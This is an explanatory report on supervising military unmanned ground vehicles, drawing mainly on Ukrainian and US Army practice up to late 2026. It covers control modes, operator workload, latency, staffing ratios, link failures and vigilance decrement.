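# Supervising unmanned ground vehicles: how much human oversight operators can sustain, and how vehicles can adjust their autonomy

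## What does supervising an unmanned ground vehicle involve?

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no driver aboard. A person may drive it remotely, software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. Supervising a UGV means giving it a task, keeping track of where it is and what surrounds it, and correcting it or taking over when something goes wrong. How much attention this takes depends mainly on how much of the driving the vehicle can do itself and on the terrain.

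The heaviest recorded use of UGVs is in Ukraine's war with Russia, and most of it is haulage. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes supplies moving toward the front by large truck as far as rear distribution points, then by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally with soldiers on foot. UGVs are now used on the last stretch, where ordinary vehicles are too easy for small attack drones to hit. They also carry wounded soldiers back. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of UGV tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat.

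The remaining tasks include mine clearance, remote mine laying and assaults by vehicles with a gun turret, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (2026). Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, adds reconnaissance, electronic warfare, deception and breaching obstacles, drawing on a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman that the army made public in September 2026.

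Units expect to lose vehicles. Bidochko recounts the rescue of a soldier who had spent 33 days stuck near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six UGVs on the way to him, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre trip. On a supply run, a supervisor's mistake loses only a machine and its load, so units can tolerate far more mistakes than a robotaxi company can. This tolerance does not extend to vehicles carrying casualties.

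### One supply run under four kinds of control

On a hypothetical but ordinary run, a tracked UGV carries water and ammunition along eight kilometres of farm track to a dugout. On the way it comes to a fallen tree, jamming cuts its radio link for two minutes, and near the end an enemy drone appears overhead.

Under **teleoperation**, one person drives the vehicle continuously over a radio or cable link, steering, working the throttle and reading the ground through its cameras. At the tree, the operator stops, pans the camera, picks a gap and steers through it. If the link drops, the picture freezes, the vehicle typically halts, and the operator can only wait or try another channel. The operator can spot the drone only in the same video that shows the ruts. After the soldiers at the dugout have unloaded the vehicle, the operator has to drive it back in the same way. Every minute of movement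 takes at least a minute of somebody's full attention. Bidochko describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a UGV covered about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours, survived a drone strike and briefly lost communications. Teleoperating a mission like that would occupy one driver, or a relay of drivers, for most of a day.

**Waypoint driving** moves much of the work to before departure. The operator places a chain of points on a map, perhaps checking them against recent drone footage, then watches as the vehicle steers itself from each point to the next. A simple waypoint follower has a planned route but very little information about what lies in front of it, so when it reaches the tree, it either stops and waits (if it has an obstacle sensor) or hits the tree. The operator then takes the controls for a few metres or draws new points around the obstruction. The vehicle can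 continue without a radio link if it can still determine its position, but jamming often blocks satellite navigation too. The operator must still deal with the drone without help from the vehicle.

In **supervised autonomy**, the vehicle senses the terrain and chooses its own path. The operator sets a destination and some limits, such as a maximum speed or an area to avoid, and then monitors. The vehicle goes around the tree unaided and keeps driving through the two minutes of silence. The operator steps in when the software fails or meets a problem it wasn't built to handle, which may well include the drone. Engineers use the term supervisory control for giving a partly autonomous vehicle goals, watching its progress and intervening when needed. The term also covers waypoint driving.

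Lava, a regiment of the Ukrainian National Guard, has described a real run of this sort. *93% of route without operator*, a Censor.NET news article online by late October 2026, reports that a UGV covered 93 percent of a 20-kilometre supply route without operator control, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. Another UGV had already scanned the route with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply vehicle navigated by that model and used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could change the route and set speeds for particular sections. The commander of the regiment's UGV battalion said that "the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and that he wants one dispatcher to manage several vehicles.

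The 93 percent figure needs care because it comes from the regiment itself and describes only one mission. It is a share of distance, so it does not show how often the operator took over, or whether anyone could safely have looked away during the 18.6 kilometres driven autonomously. A fair count of labour would also include the mapping trip, which took a vehicle and presumably somebody's time. Shelling can make such a map out of date within hours.

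Under **full autonomy**, a person would only send the vehicle off and receive it at the other end. The software would handle the tree, the silence and the drone, and a human would hear about them afterwards or not at all. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* places a run by the Lava regiment in this class, reporting nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention". But the regiment itself reported that an operator drove 1.4 kilometres of what appears to be the same run, which would place it under supervised autonomy.

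### Who decides

People often classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A machine with a human **in the loop** waits for a person's decision, while one with a human **on the loop** acts unless a person intervenes. The two can look identical while the operator is alert and the link is working. But if distraction, sleep or jamming keeps the operator from responding, the vehicle does nothing in the first arrangement and goes ahead in the second.

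Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a finer scale in 1978, in work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels of automation, a level being how much of a task the machine does without the person. Applied to the choice of a way round the fallen tree, the levels run as follows:

1. The operator finds and drives the detour with no help.
2. The computer shows every detour it has found.
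3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It drives the recommended detour if the operator approves.
6. It drives the detour after a fixed time unless the operator vetoes it.
7. It drives the detour, then tells the operator.
8. It tells the operator only if asked.
9. It tells the operator only if its software rates the event as worth reporting.
10. It drives on and leaves the operator out altogether.

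The operator is in the loop up to level 5 and moves to being on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the operator can reverse the vehicle's choice but not prevent it. At level 8 or above, the operator may be supervising in name only.

A single level of automation describes a whole vehicle poorly, since a vehicle may sense very well but be trusted with few decisions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split automation into four kinds of work, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A supply UGV might scan the track on its own, label a dark shape "possible mine" with moderate reliability, leave the operator to decide whether to pass, and then carry out the chosen manoeuvre on its own. Automating different stages relieves the operator of different work. Better sensing spares the operator from searching an image,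 while automatic steering frees the operator's hands but may leave just as much searching to do.

### Workload and situation awareness

Two measures of the operator recur throughout the research. **Workload** is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Nobody can read that share off directly, so most studies ask. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance, with 0 on the performance scale standing for perfect and 100 for failure. The operator then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of the six and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times an item wins is its weight, so the weights add up to 15, and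 the score is

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose a teleoperator rates mental demand 80, effort 70, time pressure 60, frustration 50, performance 40 and physical demand 20, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX. Both methods rely on the operator's memory of the whole task, so an hour of boredom and ninety seconds of panic can produce a moderate score. Comparisons between scores are most reliable within one experiment, because people differ in what they would rate an 80.

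**Situation awareness** is knowing what is happening around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The three parts come from the account that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s and 1990s. On the supply run, an operator might notice that the left track is slipping, understand that the rain has softened the verge, and foresee that the vehicle will bog down in the dip 50 metres ahead. In one common test, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks the operator questions about all three parts and checks the answers against the true state of the simulation.

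A driver sitting in a vehicle feels it tilt, hears the engine labour and has peripheral vision, while a teleoperator usually has a narrow, delayed view. Handing the driving to software lowers the operator's workload but does not by itself restore the missing sensory information, and an operator with little to do may also know little about what is happening.

### Why driving off-road is harder to automate than flying

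Autopilots have steered aircraft between points for decades. Above the treetops there are few obstacles, the air supports an aircraft about equally well everywhere, and a small multi-rotor drone can hover or climb when the way ahead is uncertain. A UGV has to assess the ground before driving onto it. Tall grass returns a laser pulse much as a low wall does, though the vehicle could drive through the grass, and a puddle may be five centimetres deep or a metre. Stopping to wait for advice is a poor substitute for hovering, because a stationary vehicle on an exposed track is a target and a bogged one cannot leave.

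Ditches and craters are harder to spot from a distance than rocks because they fill a smaller angle in the camera's view. A rock of height *H* at distance *R* fills an angle of about *H/R*, while a ditch of width *w*, seen from a camera at height *h*, fills only about *hw/R²*. From a camera one metre up and 20 metres away, a half-metre rock covers 1.4 degrees and a half-metre ditch covers 0.07 degrees, a twentieth as much. Doubling the distance halves the rock's angle and quarters the ditch's. A low vehicle must therefore either drive slowly enough to stop when a ditch comes into view late, or have the ditch mapped beforehand, which is one use of a mapping run like the Lava regiment's.

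Roads remove much of this difficulty because they have a firm surface, marked edges, rules and detailed maps. Off-road terrain has none of these, and hills, buildings and vegetation also block radio signals near the ground, so a UGV can lose contact with its operator where it most needs help. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, no entrant got further than about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished the next year's course of about 212 kilometres, helped by a file of closely spaced waypoints that the organisers gave every team.

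### Where practice stands in late 2026

Ukraine's army ran 31,398 UGV missions in October 2026, or about a thousand a day, according to the defence ministry. *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (Слово и дело, 2026) gives the ministry's full monthly series, which rose every month from 7,511 in January, reaching 11,028 in April and 19,935 in July. The ten months total roughly 171,000 missions. Revisions have been small. In September, UNITED24 Media reported the ministry's August figure as 25,143, and it is now 25,136.

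These figures count only successful missions, so they leave out runs that ended when the vehicle got stuck in a ditch or was hit by a drone. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that units log each success in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. Because this gives units a reason to log every run they complete, better record-keeping could explain part of the growth, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

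The published counts also do not separate the missions by kind of control. The evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that people still drive most of the vehicles remotely. UNIAN describes the fleet as remotely operated and quotes a soldier who directs missions from a basement less than 10 kilometres from the front. The Lava regiment presents its run as the first of its kind in combat, which would make little sense if supervised autonomy were already routine. A person therefore probably drives for most of the way on nearly all of those thousand missions a day, and armies find it hard to supply enough people for this.

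The most advanced public demonstration so far took place in the United States. DARPA began its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme in 2021 to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road, without satellite positioning or a pre-mapped route (Shortridge, 2026, *RACER's Finish Line*). That is a harder problem than the one the Lava regiment solved with its lidar model. By October 2025, US Army engineers were using a heavy RACER vehicle in a demonstration of breaching obstacles at Fort Hood, Texas (Shortridge, 2026).

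On 15 October 2026 four vehicles with RACER software searched for targets as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on a US Army article, describes the human role. After a simulated tip from satellite imagery, an operator assigned the mission. Setting the route only required marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then assessed the terrain themselves. Operators followed the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. The lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped for orders while two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away. A person received each detection as a cropped image. The decision to fire was the only one the software could not make. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous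 war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, as saying that "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger."

In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the vehicles gathered the information, did much of the analysis, and chose and carried out their own movements, while firing stayed at level 5. The operators only had to set the task, watch four vehicles and judge pictures, with no driving to do.

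It is hard to say how well that would hold up elsewhere. The trial was a demonstration for about two dozen visitors, against simulated threats, and the coverage includes no count of failures or takeovers. It also omits the number of operators in the room, so it doesn't establish how many vehicles one person could handle. Tom's Hardware reports that the vehicles already match a human driver's off-road speed, whereas OKDIARIO, citing the programme's official page, gives that speed as RACER's minimum goal. DARPA scheduled further tests for December 2026, this time with serving soldiers, but the press had reported no results at the time of writing.

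## Why is continuous close control of every vehicle hard to sustain?

Unlike the operators at Fort Knox, most Ukrainian operators steer by video for the whole distance. This is demanding even with one vehicle and a good link, and the demands grow with the number of vehicles and the hours they spend moving.

### Driving from a picture

Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, operated a small tracked robot called a Talon every day in Afghanistan in 2013. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, he recalls spending nearly forty minutes edging it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras gave a clear downward view of the ground its tracks were about to cross. Every few metres he stopped, switched feeds and tried to piece together a three-dimensional scene from four grainy images, while the rest of his team sat exposed. The only way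 to get a better view was to raise a camera mast on the team's armoured truck, which tied up the truck.

If a camera sits at height *h* and its picture reaches down to an angle *δ* below the horizontal, the nearest visible ground is *h*/tan *δ* away. For a camera one metre up with a picture reaching 20 degrees down, that is 2.7 metres. The operator can't see any ground nearer than that and has to steer over it from memory.

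A wider lens shrinks this blind strip but spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene. The half-metre ditch described earlier fills only 0.07 degrees at 20 metres. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, that is about one and a half pixels through a 60-degree lens and less than one through a 120-degree lens. Compressing the video for a weak link then removes more detail. Rivero writes that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, often gives Ukrainian crews as little as 10 megabits per second, and that the resulting poor video hampers them.

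The operator also loses most of the cues that a driver on board uses without thinking. The driver judges depth with two eyes and with small head movements, which shift near objects against far ones. A single fixed camera lacks both cues, although its picture gives some sense of depth while the vehicle is moving. Slope is a worse problem because a camera bolted to the hull tilts with it. In a ravine or at night, with no horizon in view, a slope steep enough to roll the vehicle can look level. A tilt gauge on the screen helps, but the operator has to remember to read it.

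Ukrainian crews do much of this work in the dark. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes how an operator with the call sign Hornet drove a supply robot over snow and ice at about 8 km/h, watching it closely to avoid losing it. Although he was at a relatively safe distance from the front, the article calls every night "exhausting and tense".

### What delay does to speed and errors

The vehicle keeps moving while the picture travels to the operator and the command travels back. With a total delay of half a second, it covers 1.1 metres at 8 km/h, or 4.2 metres at 30 km/h, before a correction takes effect.

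Even short delays make control harder. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware (1993) asked people to move a cursor onto targets while the screen lagged behind the mouse. At a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64 percent longer than with almost no lag, and the error rate rose by 214 percent. Steering through a gap involves the same cycle of moving, looking and correcting, although driving is a different task. In *Teleoperation*, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse.

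When the delay reaches a second or more, people change how they work. In experiments with a remotely controlled arm at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found that operators stopped controlling the arm continuously and instead moved it a little, waited for the result, then moved it again. This kept errors down but slowed the work, because every move added a delay. On the hypothetical supply run, a one-second delay would add half a minute to a detour around the fallen tree that took 30 small moves, and the vehicle would spend that time standing still on an exposed track.

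Delay also lowers the speed at which an operator can safely drive. The vehicle has to be able to stop within the distance *d* at which the operator can recognise a hazard. For speed *v*, reaction time *t*, link delay *τ* and braking deceleration *a*, the condition is

*v*(*t* + *τ*) + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*.

If a ditch becomes recognisable at 10 metres, the operator reacts in one second and the vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed with no delay is about 19 km/h. It falls to 16 km/h with a delay of half a second, 14 km/h with one second and 10 km/h with two. An operator who keeps driving at 19 km/h despite the delay will hit some of the ditches.

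Better equipment can remove part of the difficulty. In a US Army experiment described in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), twenty soldiers drove a simulated vehicle through an obstacle course with seven different controllers. Their times and number of collisions depended on the controller. In a separate shooting task, the soldiers preferred one controller but did better with another, which is a reason to be wary of operators' own opinions about what they can handle. In DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’*, an army official quotes a soldier who plays a tank video game every day as saying that, with a mouse and keyboard, "I can absolutely control multiple robots". The soldier may be right, but Cheng's experiment did not test control of multiple robots or driving while tired, and Cheng lists fatigue among the things that later studies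 should add.

### The people behind each vehicle

The US Army has tried for several years to find out how many soldiers a robotic combat vehicle (RCV) needs. RCVs are prototype UGVs meant to scout ahead of crewed vehicles or escort them, and soldiers operate them from an armoured control vehicle. In a 2022 trial at Fort Hood, Texas, the army used six control vehicles and 12 RCVs, or two RCVs per control vehicle (Aliotta, 2022, *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*). The army had learned from a 2020 trial in Colorado that a crew of two could drive, shoot and communicate from a fighting vehicle, but that technology had to lighten the crew's mental burden during long operations. It also concluded that RCVs would not add much to a unit until three technologies matured, including a dependable control link and autonomous movement.

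RAND, an American research organisation, assumed the same ratio in a tabletop exercise in 2020. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the players controlled their RCVs by an enhanced form of teleoperation, with no more than two per control vehicle, and this prevented them from massing the robots against an enemy position. The exercise illustrates how such a limit can restrict tactics, but it is not evidence that two is the right number, because the limit was a rule of the game.

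The ratio of robots to control vehicles got worse in 2024. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that a platoon began an exercise in July with two control vehicles for four robots. The soldiers found that they needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively, and they used three in their next exercise, in September, which left one and a third robots per control vehicle. Driving was not the only reason for the change, since the platoon also had to work across several radio networks and report to its company commander. But any unit that uses UGVs in combat will have to do those tasks too, so the ratio should account for them.

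A colonel quoted by Lacdan said that the army had a "two Soldiers to one robot" ratio in some cases and was working towards one soldier controlling many robots. Two soldiers per robot make sense if one drives while the other searches the camera picture or aims a weapon. DefenseScoop reported that an official at an earlier army conference asked whether one operator could control two robots, so the army was then still trying to reach a quarter of the staffing per robot that the colonel described.

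Progress since then has come mostly in the air. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes an April 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which soldiers attacked a mock defensive position with dozens of small drones and two UGVs carrying explosives. Each drone had its own operator. The brigade also tried giving one soldier three drones, but its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this "didn't work that well". Later tests with three to five drones went more smoothly, and Bell wants one operator to control as many as 30. He also wanted UGVs that would not get stuck, and more practice for his soldiers in driving them.

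Military Times reports, however, that soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as missions became more complex in a recent US Army Research Laboratory study. In a two-week simulation, 13 soldiers operated a mixed force against human-controlled opponents. The force included a crewed control vehicle, two RCVs, an aircraft and a shared supply of small drones. The study is good evidence that a well-staffed team can manage such a force without overload. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement saves labour, because thirteen people is a generous crew for two ground robots and an aircraft.

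### Ukrainian crews

Ukraine's supply robots are simpler than RCVs, but operating them also takes several people. On a run described in CEPA's *Mechanical medics transform Ukraine's frontline*, one soldier drove, a second navigated, and a third carried a shotgun to defend the team against enemy drones. The robot reached the front in less than an hour. On the way back, the team found another of its UGVs broken down on the road and sent out a recovery robot. Its driver needed several attempts to hook the broken vehicle.

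People other than the driver do much of the work of operating a UGV. DW watched a brigade near Kupiansk send out a UGV whose driver was 40 kilometres away, while a crew at a different command post flew a reconnaissance drone alongside it. Kyiv Post reports that in another brigade a reconnaissance drone always goes ahead of an evacuation UGV, and armed drones often fly overhead to attack Russian soldiers or drones that threaten the UGV. The reconnaissance drones show some of what the driver cannot see from a camera near the ground, but they require another crew.

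Upkeep also takes time and people. The crew in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* spends hours charging batteries while delivery requests pile up. If a robot gets stuck or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres to recover it, exposed to the drones it was meant to keep them away from. Rivero adds that Ukrainian brigades place workshops of ten to twelve people inside their unmanned systems battalions. An interviewee in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* says that using more UGVs means training more operators, technicians and planners. Bidochko writes in War on the Rocks that the fleet still needs people, but fewer of them within range of drones.

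None of these accounts gives the length of a shift. DW and Frontliner both describe the work as nightly. A run of a few hours fits within one night's duty, but round-the-clock control would not.

### Eight people for one vehicle

The number of operators that a vehicle needs is

people = seats × hours of control per day ÷ hours each person can work per day.

Suppose a vehicle needs two operators at a time, as in the American ratio, and must be controlled 24 hours a day. If each operator can work effectively for six hours a day, the vehicle needs 2 × 24 ÷ 6 = 8 people.

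The six-hour stint is an assumption. Eight-hour stints would reduce the number of people needed to six, and four-hour stints would raise it to twelve. Eight-hour stints may be unrealistic, because operators lose alertness during long watches. The formula also assumes that nobody is ill, on leave or in training. If a fifth of the roster is absent at any time, keeping eight people available requires a roster of ten. An escort drone with one operator seat, staffed on the same terms, would add four people, and mechanics and recovery teams would add more.

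The real case closest to round-the-clock control is an armed UGV that, according to its unit, held a position for 45 days in 2025. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, which carries a heavy machine gun, and reports that it defended an intersection against repeated Russian assaults. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that his soldiers held the position "with a single robot" (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*) and that only the UGV was present there (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*).

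Both statements can be true and still leave out most of the people involved. Small Wars Journal reports that continuous drone surveillance detected enemy movement and passed targets to the robot's remote operator. Kirichenko reports that the robot was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. If someone was at the robot's controls throughout, that job alone would have taken four people working six hours a day each, and the drones would have needed their own roster. The unit has not published its roster, and the operator may well have rested until the drone crews raised an alarm. That would have been much easier with a stationary gun than with a moving vehicle, which has to be steered.

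The story also rests on the unit's own account, which Kirichenko calls a claim. Even if it is true, it shows only that soldiers can hold a position from a distance, not that doing so takes less labour.

### When the link fails

More people cannot rescue close control from a broken link. Eight rested operators with a frozen picture are no more use than one.

For Rivero's team in Afghanistan, losing contact with the vehicle behind buildings and in ditches was the most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. Ukrainian crews have more options, choosing between satellite links, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and relays carried by drones according to range, terrain and jamming. Rivero writes that they still struggle to keep a reliable connection, partly because of Russian jamming and interference from Ukrainian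 electronic equipment. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that crews need backup radios, airborne relays and workarounds for lost signals.

Backup links help most when they fail for different reasons. If two links each worked 90 percent of the time and failed independently, the operator would have no connection only 1 percent of the time. But a hill can block two radios at once, and a strong jammer may cover both their frequencies. Kirichenko notes that UGVs are harder to jam than aerial drones.

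Satellite links avoid the hills but make operators dependent on the company that runs them. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals using Starshield, the secure version of Starlink, began losing their connection when they moved faster than a certain speed. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds between 72 and 161 km/h and reports that SpaceX imposed the restriction at the White House's request, although a specialist it interviewed did not rule out a software fault. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026) reported that the disruption hampered communications within the Ukrainian military. A supply robot moving at 8 km/h is far below those speeds, so the episode does not show that UGVs stopped. It should still worry their crews, because the disruption appeared across the whole combat zone at once, without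 warning, and no unit could have fixed it.

A vehicle that drives itself through gaps in the operator's control needs a great deal of computing power to find its way across a battlefield, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complex. A computer elsewhere may save the operator some steering, but its results have to travel over the same vulnerable link.

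### Would it scale to a brigade?

In an analysis published by the Modern War Institute on 29 September 2026, retired US Army colonel Dave Rowland and retired command sergeant major Brian Hester say they want autonomous systems to move ahead of a brigade's soldiers to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes, while others carry supplies or interfere with enemy drones. According to Military Times, they argue that a brigade cannot expand its use of autonomy if every unmanned vehicle needs a soldier to control it continuously. Soldiers would have to progress from operating single systems to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and finally to giving whole autonomous formations a mission and letting them work out how to carry it out.

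Suppose a brigade of 4,000 soldiers has 100 UGVs, each needing two operators at all times. The staffing formula gives eight people per vehicle, so the brigade would need 800 operators, a fifth of its strength, not counting mechanics or drone pilots. With only one operator per vehicle at a time, it would still need 400.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that vehicles are controlled around the clock, and Ukraine's experience shows how much the result changes without it. Ukrainian units completed about a thousand missions a day in October 2026, nearly all of them probably by remote control. If an average mission lasts three hours and needs two people at the controls, it takes six person-hours, or one person's daily stint, so a day's missions require about a thousand people. Adding a two-person drone crew to every mission would double that to two thousand. The ministry counts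 only successful missions, so if as many fail as succeed, the total doubles again to four thousand. That is a serious commitment, but an army of several hundred thousand can find that many people, especially if the alternative is to send soldiers down the same roads on foot.

Units have expanded the work a good deal on this basis. Bidochko reports that monthly robotic deliveries in the 3rd Assault Brigade rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. Rivero reports that one of the brigade's UGVs delivers at most 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) per mission. At that load, delivering 300 tons takes a single brigade nearly 1,500 trips a month, or about 50 a day.

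Close control suits these missions partly because they are usually short. Bringing out a wounded soldier typically takes about three hours, according to Kyiv Post, though the Bizon evacuation took 12. The routes also repeat, so drivers get to know them. A supply vehicle can usually turn back or wait for another night, which is partly why RAND considers link and navigation problems less serious in support work than in infantry combat. The results can also easily justify two people's full attention for an evening. Zinkevych told Tucha that his unit sent two UGVs loaded with explosives to destroy a dugout and the soldiers in it, a task that would otherwise have taken up to eight people.

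A thousand three-hour missions a day amount to about 3,000 vehicle-hours, so on average only about 125 UGVs are under way at once along the entire front. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, by Rivero's count, and most of those that survive must spend most of the day parked or charging. If even 1,500 of them had to scout, guard or patrol continuously under two-seat control, they would need 12,000 operators. Rowland and Hester's brigade would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its 100 UGVs would need only 100 operators if each vehicle drove for three hours a day, but a force that sends its robots ahead to search and screen needs many of them active together for as long as the operation lasts.

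## How long can an operator stay alert?

The staffing calculations for round-the-clock control used an assumed six hours of effective work per person per day, but did not include a limit on how long someone can watch a screen without a break. Psychologists have studied monotonous watching tasks since the Second World War and found that people begin to miss things within half an hour.

Those tasks resemble supervised autonomy more than teleoperation. A teleoperator is always steering and sees the result of each correction. An operator whose vehicle drives itself mostly watches for hazards, such as mines, collapsed verges or drones, and finds none for most of the trip. Psychologists call the ability to sustain this kind of attention vigilance. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the **vigilance decrement**.

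### Mackworth's clock

Despite being well trained and motivated, British radar operators on long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter that the US National Research Council published in 1993 with tank crews in mind, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He published his main experiment in 1948.

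In the Mackworth clock test, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second, and the person watching had to report when it occasionally skipped a step (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, 2022). Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both fit the schedule usually described for the test, in which the 12 skips fell within 20 minutes and ten minutes without any followed. Over the half-hour, that averages one skip in every 150 steps.

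In the two-hour version, people caught about 84 percent of the skips in the first half-hour, 74 percent in the second, 73 percent in the third and 72 percent in the last. The average watcher missed about two of the 12 skips in the first half-hour and about three of the 12 in each later one. The miss rate rose by more than half, and the rise appeared almost as soon as the second half-hour began.

Mackworth also tested people who worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and worked again, and the rest fully restored their performance. A second group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when they were told by telephone, after an hour, to try harder. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals after an hour, when a second display would show an aircraft supposedly entering a danger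 zone, but this made no difference.

Later researchers found the same decline with many other signals, though its size varied. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. Detection of stationary signals, such as a spot of light, fell only slightly, and nearly all of the loss occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing attention. He also found that detection during a watch depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. If a UGV operator can barely make out a ditch when rested, that difficulty matters more than the vigilance decrement.

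Teichner's comparison covered signals that appeared on a clean background in a known place. In a camera view of a farm track, the background is cluttered, the picture moves constantly, and the operator doesn't know where a signal will appear, so his figure of 35 minutes is a rough guide at best. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline can begin within the first few minutes under especially demanding conditions.

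### Failing to see and declining to report

An operator may miss a mine because they can no longer tell it from a stone, or because they still see the difference but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes by counting false alarms as well as hits.

Take an operator who judges pictures that a vehicle has flagged as possible mines. The theory assumes that each picture gives the operator some strength of evidence. Harmless pictures produce a bell curve of values, and pictures of real mines produce a second bell curve further up the scale. The operator reports a mine whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′* (d-prime), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

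*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The cut-off's height above the centre of the harmless curve is −*z*(false-alarm rate). Here are an operator's results at the start of a watch and two ways they might look an hour later:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 1.64 |
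| Later, false alarms steady | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 1.64 |
| Later, false alarms down | 75% | 1.5% | 2.84 | 2.17 |

The operator misses a quarter of the mines in both later cases. Where the false alarm rate is unchanged, the cut-off has stayed in place but the two curves have moved closer together, so the operator has become less able to detect mines. Where false alarms have fallen, sensitivity has hardly changed, and the operator misses more mines mostly because they have raised the cut-off and become more reluctant to report one.

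*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decrement often occurs because watchers become more cautious about reporting signals. It finds true losses of sensitivity mainly where signals are faint, events come quickly, or the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. Judi See and colleagues pooled the published experiments in 1995 and found that losses of sensitivity were more common than this suggests.

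Growing caution can be perfectly reasonable. If misses and false alarms cost the same and a proportion *p* of the pictures show mines, the cut-off that minimises errors is

*d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*.

For a *d′* of 2.93, the starting cut-off of 1.64 is best if the operator expects about 37 percent of pictures to show a mine. If the operator learns on the job that only 10 percent do, the best cut-off rises to 2.21, which gives 76 percent hits and 1.3 percent false alarms. Learning alone, without tiredness, could therefore produce almost exactly the cautious case in the table. Experiments encourage this kind of learning because, as Teichner points out, the practice session usually has far more signals than the test.

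On a supply run, a missed mine and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the best cut-off for the same operator falls to 1.19, giving 96 percent hits and 12 percent false alarms. A commander can undo much of a cautious shift in the cut-off by making clear that false alarms are acceptable, but no instruction will restore lost sensitivity.

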